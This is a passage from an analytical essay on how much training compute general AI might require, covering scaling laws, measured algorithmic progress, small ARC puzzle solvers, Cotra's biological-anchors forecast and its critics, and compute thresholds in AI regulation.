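Curves for reinforcement learning are newer and less regular. The amounts of compute grew quickly, with more than a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on the subject, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The share of problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

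R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute C grows. At C_mid the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the result at 100,000 hours.

The ceiling depended on details of the training recipe. The chips that generated the model's attempts and the chips that trained it did slightly different arithmetic, so they assigned different probabilities to each token. Computing the last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. With the same kind of model and the same problems, no amount of compute would reach a pass mark of 55% on the first curve, but a finite amount would on the second.

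Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted curves to small runs and used them to predict runs with up to 100 times the compute. The average score did not extrapolate well, but an Elo rating did. Elo is a rating system from chess, and here each pair of agents played the same levels and the higher score won. Ten times the compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead beats the weaker one about 80% of the time.

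In Craftax, the best model size shrank over part of the range as the budget grew. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that there is no reason to expect scaling laws in every environment.

For language models, the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. On a task called BoxNet, the trained Qwen model solved 9.9% of problems at the first attempt, up from 3.8%. Often, and especially in maths, training raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. A result about how much reinforcement learning a skill takes may therefore not hold for a different base model or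 set of problems.

### A forecast that treats scaling laws as an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. It uses scaling laws to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model whose output a trained judge can't tell from a person's over a long stretch of work.

Scaling laws predict how a model's loss falls toward the lowest possible loss. The gap between the two measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 0.01 nats per token and the judge needs odds of 100 to 1 before deciding. Those odds take about 4.6 nats of evidence, which is about 460 tokens, or roughly a page. For the model to pass for human over 46,000 tokens, the gap must be a hundred times smaller. If the gap is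 inversely proportional to the cube root of training compute, that takes a million times as much compute. People are less perceptive than an ideal judge, so the method also includes a simple model of how well they can tell human and machine text apart.

A model that passes this test can do whatever a person could have done by writing the same amount. But a model might do the work well without writing like a person, and so need less training. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a forum post about the approach, therefore presents the result as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long sequences. It does not predict that developers will train models to copy people exactly.

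The bound depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the runs that people have measured, and a small error in the estimated floor matters a great deal when the gap between a model's loss and that floor is tiny. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the method to forecast dates, with the warning that the forecasts are not its authors' all-things-considered views. The method gives an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI, so quoting the result as the compute that such AI "requires" mistakes an upper bound for an estimate of the minimum.

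### When small transformers fail

The most direct experimental support for the current-methods claim is that small transformers fail at things large ones can do. In the GPT-3 paper, researchers tested a family of models on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by about 10%, so in that family, learning from examples required a larger model.

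But the same test shows that such a failure can depend on how researchers pose the question. When they put examples in the prompt, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, Turing-NLG, a model from another developer with about six times as many parameters (17 billion).

Training can also fail when a network is large enough to represent the solution, as it did for the networks that could represent a parity but were too narrow for gradient descent to find it. This supports the claim that only today's methods need enormous scale, but it leaves open whether another procedure could find the same small network.

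Evidence from many developers is stronger, since they will not all have made the same mistakes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best models reach. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models that fell within the boundary differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In maths the boundary kept advancing, so the best models scored higher each year with the same pre-training compute.

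The four stable benchmarks provide about the strongest experimental support there is for a practical version of the current-methods claim, at least for those scores and years. The maths result may partly reflect compute that this count leaves out, such as that used for reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer who had treated the older maths boundary as a minimum would have been wrong within a few years.

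### When the curve flattens

Critics of scaling often expect a plateau, where more compute stops helping. If transformers' loss curve went flat for good before they reached general intelligence, scaling would not be sufficient, which would refute the weak hypothesis as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it.

If transformers plateaued permanently, the any-method claim would be just as open as before. A compact algorithm might still exist, or the only methods that work might need even more compute than transformers have used. The plateau would also remove a possible upper bound on the compute required, because no transformer would ever reach general intelligence with a known amount.

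Apparent plateaus have also misled people. Before GPT-3, some researchers noted that doubling the size of a leading model had improved its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and argued that making models even larger was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the previous record by 8%, without any examples in its prompt.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling law had to break down at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or about 9×10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Under their recipe, the amount of data grows only as about the fourth root of compute, so data would eventually run short. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, data grows as about the square root of compute, so the shortage comes much later. The predicted limit therefore depended on the recipe. MAI-Thinking-1's main training phase used about seven times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues predicted their law would break down.

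Scaling can also become unprofitable while it is still improving models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although it had improved as much as scaling laws predicted. The decision reflects what customers would pay for and is little evidence of what compute can achieve.

Forethought instead concludes that the poor returns of current systems may suggest that other approaches scale much better, with the human mind as an example. The slope alone is weak evidence for this, because the curve would look the same whether the method is crude or the task gets steeply harder, as it would if each further cut in loss depended on ever rarer facts.

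### Who has looked for a compact method?

No one has yet shown a compact method that reaches general intelligence. How much this supports the any-method claim depends on how hard people have looked, and there are reasons to think the search has been lopsided.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the parts of deep learning by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The field accepted deep networks only decades later, once researchers could train them on graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to classify cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

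Today's chips favour the designs that are already dominant. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips built for deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the field could commit further to transformers for this reason and neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run, such as models that generate text by diffusion.

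Funding also favors methods that keep improving with scale. Khatri and colleagues found that methods which look better on a small budget can do worse on a large one, and they recommend choosing methods by extrapolating their performance to larger budgets. That is sensible for a company that plans to use 10²⁶ FLOP, but it rules out methods that do very well at 10²⁰ FLOP and then stop improving.

However, the hardware lottery is weaker evidence for an overlooked compact method than it may seem. Its most famous example, the neural network, was held back because it needed more computing than people had. A compact method would be cheap to test. If it needed 10²⁰ FLOP and ran only on ordinary processors at 10¹² FLOP per second, a hundred processors would finish in about 12 days, which many universities could afford. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded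 on different hardware.

If nobody has found a compact method, the probability that one exists depends heavily on how thorough the search has been. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the probability that a findable compact method exists was 50% before any search. If it exists, each researcher-year of relevant work has some small chance of finding it. If nobody has found it, the probability that it exists is q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that the search would have missed it.

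| Researcher-years that count as searching | Chance of finding it, per year | Probability of missing it (q) | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, all AI research | 1 in 20,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5,000, only work on compact methods | 1 in 20,000 | 78% | 44% |
| 5,000, only work on compact methods | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5,000, only work on compact methods | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 49.9% |

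The first two rows differ only in whether the years spent making transformers larger count as a search for a compact method. If they do, the failure to find one is nearly conclusive evidence that none exists. If they don't, it lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 44%. The last two rows show that the difficulty of the search, which nobody knows, matters just as much.

The calculation covers only methods that people could find. The strong form of the any-method claim covers every algorithm, including those no one would ever find. For algorithms no one would ever find, q is 1, so even a long failed search doesn't change the probability.

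## What falling compute costs and very small solvers show

Nobody has found a compact method that reaches general intelligence, but people keep finding ways to achieve more limited abilities with less compute. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen for more than a decade. In 2025, researchers built networks with between 76,000 and 27 million parameters that solved reasoning puzzles on which far larger language models had failed.

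### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in training compute that successive models need to reach a fixed level of performance. If one model reaches a score with 10²² FLOP and another reaches it two years later with 10²¹, the compute needed has fallen tenfold in two years.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute image recognition models needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at sorting photographs. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving about every 15 months.

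The comparison is harder for language models, because old and new ones rarely reach the same loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) therefore fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in which loss depends on parameters and data, and let the value of each parameter and training token grow exponentially with the year of publication. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Over nine years that is a factor of about 22,000, although the data include no fall that large.

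Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability and fitted

capability = k·log(training compute) + b

This formula has the same form as the one that reconciled two of Altman's observations, with b rising as methods improve. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They attributed to b any rise in capability that k could not account for. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, depending mostly on which family is used to estimate k.

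*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a rate of about 3.5 times per year. The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. For each capability level, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute to date and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year, or about 60 by a weighted average.

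In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of them using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the period, better text increased efficiency by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and text together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, compared with the 44 times obtained by multiplying the two gains.

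| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | accuracy on photographs | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on text | about 2.8× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | model capability | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | score on an index of benchmarks | 16× to 60× |
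| Patel and Han | ten fairly easy tests, small runs | 1.57× |

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. It describes the evidence as shoddy. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark, so a trend line may rest on only a few points. One such line implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

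Some of the fall in training compute is also only apparent. In one early case of distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took only 3% of the compute used to train the larger one. Published totals normally count only the small model's training and leave out the larger model's.

### Ten more years of halving

Suppose that a model reached general intelligence today with 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that the largest runs have already passed according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, it would halve 15 times in ten years:

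10²⁶ / 2¹⁵ ≈ 3×10²¹ FLOP

That is about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The requirement would drop below 10²⁵ FLOP, the earlier example of "huge", in a little over two years. But the result depends heavily on the halving time. After ten years, the total would be about 2.6×10²³ FLOP with a halving every 14 months, and about 6×10¹⁸ FLOP with a halving every 5 months.

The past decline in compute requirements is good evidence that earlier training methods used more compute than necessary. Epoch AI's example is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of exam questions, with about the same amount of training compute. GPT-3's score therefore did not require as much compute as it took in 2020. The improvement did not take a new kind of method, since both models are transformers trained by gradient descent.

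The trend doesn't show where the fall in compute will end, because each model that needs less compute lowers only the upper bound on the amount required. At MIRI's rate of 60 times a year, 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink in ten years to about 1.7×10⁸, which McCarthy's 1970s laboratory computer could have performed in two minutes. The rate must slow down long before that, but a curve gives little sign beforehand that it is about to flatten.

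### Gains that appear only at large scale

A developer with little compute may not gain much from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with recent improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

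They then repeated the comparison with larger runs. For an easy loss target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and for a harder one 29 times. When they extended the two curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, three factors made up the total gain:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on size and data
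- 3.7 from switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice
- 2.6 from everything else

These factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, whose value rises with the size of the run.

*From AGI to ASI* argues instead that the gains come largely from many small improvements that add up. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they tested the improvements, but they extrapolate far beyond the scale of their experiments. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the Gundlach paper used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about runs of 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that people have spent years tuning transformers at every size and hardly any time tuning LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

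Two other findings favour their account. Patel and Han's slow rate of 1.57 comes from runs of no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, where gains that depend on scale would be small. And Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that mixtures of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a fixed factor of two, gave a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in another, and that the gain grew with compute in both. In Forethought's comparison, which uses figures from the earlier version of the paper, a developer who increased compute along with the leading companies became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, while one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP became 155 times more efficient, nearly all of it from switching to transformers.

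This makes the ten-year extrapolation doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new architecture performs as well as the old one would with 10 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 100 times at 10²³ and 1,000 times at 10²⁶. As the leading companies move from the smallest of these runs to the largest, their advantage over the old architecture grows a hundredfold, although nobody has invented anything since. For any fixed level of performance, however, the compute needed falls once, when the architecture arrives, and then stays the same. Another such architecture might greatly reduce the compute needed for general intelligence in one step, but extrapolating the trend can't predict when that would happen. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024, writing that their results were not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern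 improvement.

The record is therefore less encouraging for compact methods than the headline rate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give over the same period. But the record covers only techniques that developers kept, so it leaves out methods that do well only on small compute budgets. The experiments also compared only neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they don't establish the minimum compute that other methods would need.

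### Three tiny puzzle solvers

The best-known small systems of recent years solve Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows three to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which paid online workers solved 77% of a public set on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

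#### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published this model in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and never trains on ordinary text.

1. The training program takes about a thousand puzzles and makes many altered copies of each by swapping colours and by rotating or flipping the grids. Each puzzle also gets its own list of numbers, which the network learns and uses to tell one rule from another.
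2. The network reads a grid together with that list. A fast module updates its internal state several times, then a slow module updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats.
3. The network writes out a complete answer, then carries its internal state into another round and tries to improve on it, for up to 16 rounds in training.
4. To answer a test question, it solves many altered copies, reverses the alterations and submits the two most common answers.

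Sapient reported that its model scored 40% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, evaluated the model, it scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported in an August 2025 post, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, that the hierarchy of fast and slow modules made little difference, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did about as well. Much of the score came from the repeated rounds in step 3.

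The list of numbers for each puzzle is a more basic limitation, because the network can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's example pairs.

#### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, kept the repeated rounds and dropped the hierarchy. Her network has two layers and 7 million parameters, and it holds a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times using the question, the draft and the scratchpad's previous contents, then revises the draft from the scratchpad, and repeats the whole procedure. Running the two layers many times makes them act, in effect, like a much deeper network.

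Vahdati and colleagues report that the small network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles and measured 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4.5, a far larger model, had scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison slightly favors the small network, which had trained on the examples from the test puzzles, while GPT-4.5 saw them only in its prompt. It still shows that the method mattered more than the size for this one kind of task.

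Training the model took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips, which is at most about 10²¹ FLOP. The model has 25,000 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, but its training may have used only about 300 times less compute.

#### CompressARC

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University went furthest. Their solver, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle from random values, with no prior training.

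1. The network turns a short code, a list of numbers with some randomness in it, into all of the puzzle's grids at once, including the missing answer.
2. The program counts the bits needed to write down the code, plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes on the grids that the puzzle shows.
3. Gradient descent changes the code and the parameters to make this total smaller.
4. The program reads off whatever the network now produces in place of the missing grid.

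CompressARC relies on the idea that the shortest description of the visible grids probably contains the rule, which then fills in the gap. AIXI favors short programs for the same reason. CompressARC solved 34% of the public training puzzles and 20% of the harder public evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, or at most about 3.5×10¹⁶ FLOP. By Byrnes's estimate, a human brain does about that much computation in six minutes.

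The network has built-in knowledge about ARC puzzles, though. Liao and Gu designed it so that swapping colours, rotating the grids or reordering the examples makes no difference to how it works.

### Frontier models on the same puzzles

Large models have overtaken the small solvers by a wide margin on this sort of reasoning. Before that, the small solvers could be taken as evidence that size was the wrong approach to it. The frontier model scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026.

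| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% (public puzzles) | 4% (public puzzles) | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 40% | 6% | – |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% | 2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | undisclosed | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | undisclosed | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

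ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. The three small solvers can't play them because they turn one grid into another and can't choose actions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier system scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. By late July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model.

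The next jump depended partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, largely by writing each game's mechanics as short logical rules in its own notation. A very large model was therefore doing something close to the search for compact rules that Chollet recommends.

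Cheap systems have also improved. The ARC Prize competition allows $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In 2025, the winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 under similar limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, the best entry scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. All the winning programs can run offline. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored lower, at 72.56%.

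### What a counterexample would need

A system that refuted the any-method claim would have to meet three conditions.

First, the system must have the breadth of general intelligence, and a high score on one kind of puzzle is a very small part of that. Second, it must be small in all six of the resources described earlier, counting any knowledge its designers built in. Third, no large model may have helped, whether by writing the training data, grading the attempts or supplying the starting parameters. The third condition follows from the second, but people often forget it, so it deserves a separate check.

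| System | Breadth | All resources small? | No large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | no; only puzzles it has trained on | yes, against 10²⁵ FLOP | yes |
| Tiny Recursive Model | no; only puzzles it has trained on | yes; at most about 10²¹ FLOP to train | yes |
| CompressARC | no; only ARC grids | yes, apart from the built-in symmetries | yes |
| ARC Prize 2026 winners | no; ARC tasks | running compute yes; the limit leaves out earlier training | not established |

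CompressARC comes closest to meeting the last two conditions. It has no hidden training run, and its designers' contribution fits into a short program. But it is as narrow as a chess program, and nobody has shown how to broaden it without adding resources. For a second kind of problem, somebody would have to work out new symmetries, or a learning process would have to discover them from data, which takes compute.

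The small solvers also need to store little knowledge, because an ARC puzzle contains nearly everything needed to solve it. Most of what a capable person does depends on facts about the world that no single problem contains. At two bytes per parameter, the Tiny Recursive Model takes up about 14 megabytes, less than a quarter of the 62 megabytes that ten million independent facts would take.

These solvers therefore refute only a narrow version of the claim that general intelligence needs enormous scale whatever the method. In that version, which few defenders of scaling have held, every method needs a huge model to do any abstract reasoning at all. The solvers are better evidence against treating very large language models' failure on a puzzle as a sign of how much scale the puzzle requires, as was common in early 2025.

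Small language models can do a far wider range of tasks than any puzzle solver, but those trained on the output of large models fail the third condition.

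## What the difference means for forecasts and for limits on computing power

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend on how little compute could be enough, and so do laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Experiments on transformers show roughly how much today's methods need. If every method needs about as much, a forecaster can estimate when that amount will become affordable, and a regulator can watch for training runs of that size. If only today's methods need it, a new algorithm could let AI match people earlier than forecast, using too little compute for the law to apply.

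### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, or TAI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her "anchors" are quantities from biology that she used to guess how much compute the training run would take. Her main estimate starts from the brain and the methods of 2020:

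1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra assumes that a neural network would need ten times as much to match it.
2. A network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, judging by the largest networks of the time.
3. A scaling law suggests that a network of that size needs about 10¹³ training examples.
4. Each example covers a certain stretch of the model's working time, called the horizon. Predicting a word takes about a second, but learning whether a research project succeeded might take a year.

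Multiplying these gives

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

or about 10²⁹ FLOP for a horizon of one second and 3×10³⁶ for a horizon of one year. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her own medians, which come from multiplying whole ranges of values, run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

She added three other anchors and gave each a probability of being the route that needs the least computing power. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she left 10% for the possibility that all the anchors' estimates are far too low.

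| Anchor | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Compute needed halves every | Median FLOP needed by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3×10²⁹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 3 years | 3×10³⁰ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 2 years | 3×10³¹ | 30% |
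| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ | 15% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ | 10% |

Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could buy, assuming that computing would get cheaper and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. This gives about 4×10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to the estimate of 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4. Her forecast is the year when a developer can first afford the required amount, and its median was about 2050. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced the report, that many of the inputs were uncertain.

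The medians for 2100, in the fourth column, include a floor on compute. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would reduce each requirement by a factor of 100 to 100,000 and then level off. These limits are guesses about how much researchers will improve their methods this century, and no theorem supports them. Even the lowest median, 10²⁶ FLOP, is 100 times the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP she estimated a brain performs in 32 years. Developers could already afford 10²⁴ FLOP by the early 2020s, so if someone had found a method that learned as efficiently as a brain, compute would not have delayed transformative AI until 2050.

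### Can an estimate for one method date another?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach in a dialogue with imagined opponents. He argued that AGI's arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first.

In his view, an estimate based on the brain fails because "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general intelligence will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations is no better, and only seems better because we know less about how brains use operations.

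He also tested Cotra's rate of progress against the past. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, researchers using only 2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. Techniques from 2006 should have been enough for professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both implications absurd. Later experiments support him on GPT-2, at least in direction. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, described in the previous section, implies that at a typical 2023 budget an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as a transformer.

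A defender of Cotra can answer that her figure is only a soft upper bound, because if a brute-force method would work with 10³⁴ FLOP, a better method would need less. Yudkowsky gives this argument to an imagined opponent and replies that nobody knows whether the brute-force method would work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. But he had also said that Cotra's figure was predictably too high, and he conceded "some justice" in the complaint that he couldn't hold both views. In the end he said that the method tells us very little and that, separately, his own view implied an earlier date.

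Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied on 23 December 2021 that the report did not assume that today's methods would be the ones to succeed. He argued that by the time the expensive route is affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. He thought something close to the GPT design could probably work, given decades of further innovation. He also doubted that a new paradigm would replace deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

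Karnofsky's reply works for the latest plausible date. Cotra was estimating r(m) for neural networks like those of 2020, and if that estimate is right, the any-method claim could be false without making that date any later. But an upper bound doesn't show how much sooner a better method might arrive, so Yudkowsky's objection stands on that point. Anyone who treats 2050 as a best guess has to assume that methods that need less computing power won't arrive much earlier, or that something else will cause a delay.

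### What went wrong with the forecast

In February 2026, Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened. She had been close on spending and on the price of computing. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

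Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's measured rate for image recognition and then assumed a slower one, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for an ability that no model has yet. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put measured values into a 2023 update of her model by Tom Davidson, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

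Astral Codex Ten also finds that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened. Transformers have gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested the exact recipe he expected to stall. He was right that a 2050 forecast was too late, but mainly because existing methods progressed faster. The any-method claim did not contribute to the error, since the compute that current methods need was falling much faster than Cotra had assumed.

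Newer forecasts treat algorithmic progress differently. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it depends on the amount of research, including research by AI systems, and each gain is harder to find than the last. A low minimum for computing power would matter more in this model than it did in Cotra's, because faster research would reach it sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute now put their central estimates in the 2030s, and recommend that independent institutions test the models' core assumptions, as happens with climate models.

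### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

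California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the law, a state agency is to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions.

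Supporters value compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, but they can't test its abilities until it exists. Because large training runs are expensive, most researchers and small companies fall below the thresholds. If new dangers appear first in the largest models, regulators will see them and can revise the rule before smaller models pose the same dangers.

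Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues against fixed compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, distillation and extra computing at the time of use can all make a model more capable without adding much to its own training compute, and smaller models often outperform larger, older ones. Hooker recommends thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

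Her criticism applies to a fixed threshold even if only today's methods need enormous scale. MAI-Thinking-1's main training phase used about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, which on its own is below the European threshold, yet the model is far more capable than GPT-3. Improvements within the transformer family have been enough to bring the computing power needed for some abilities below a given threshold.

#### How long a threshold lasts

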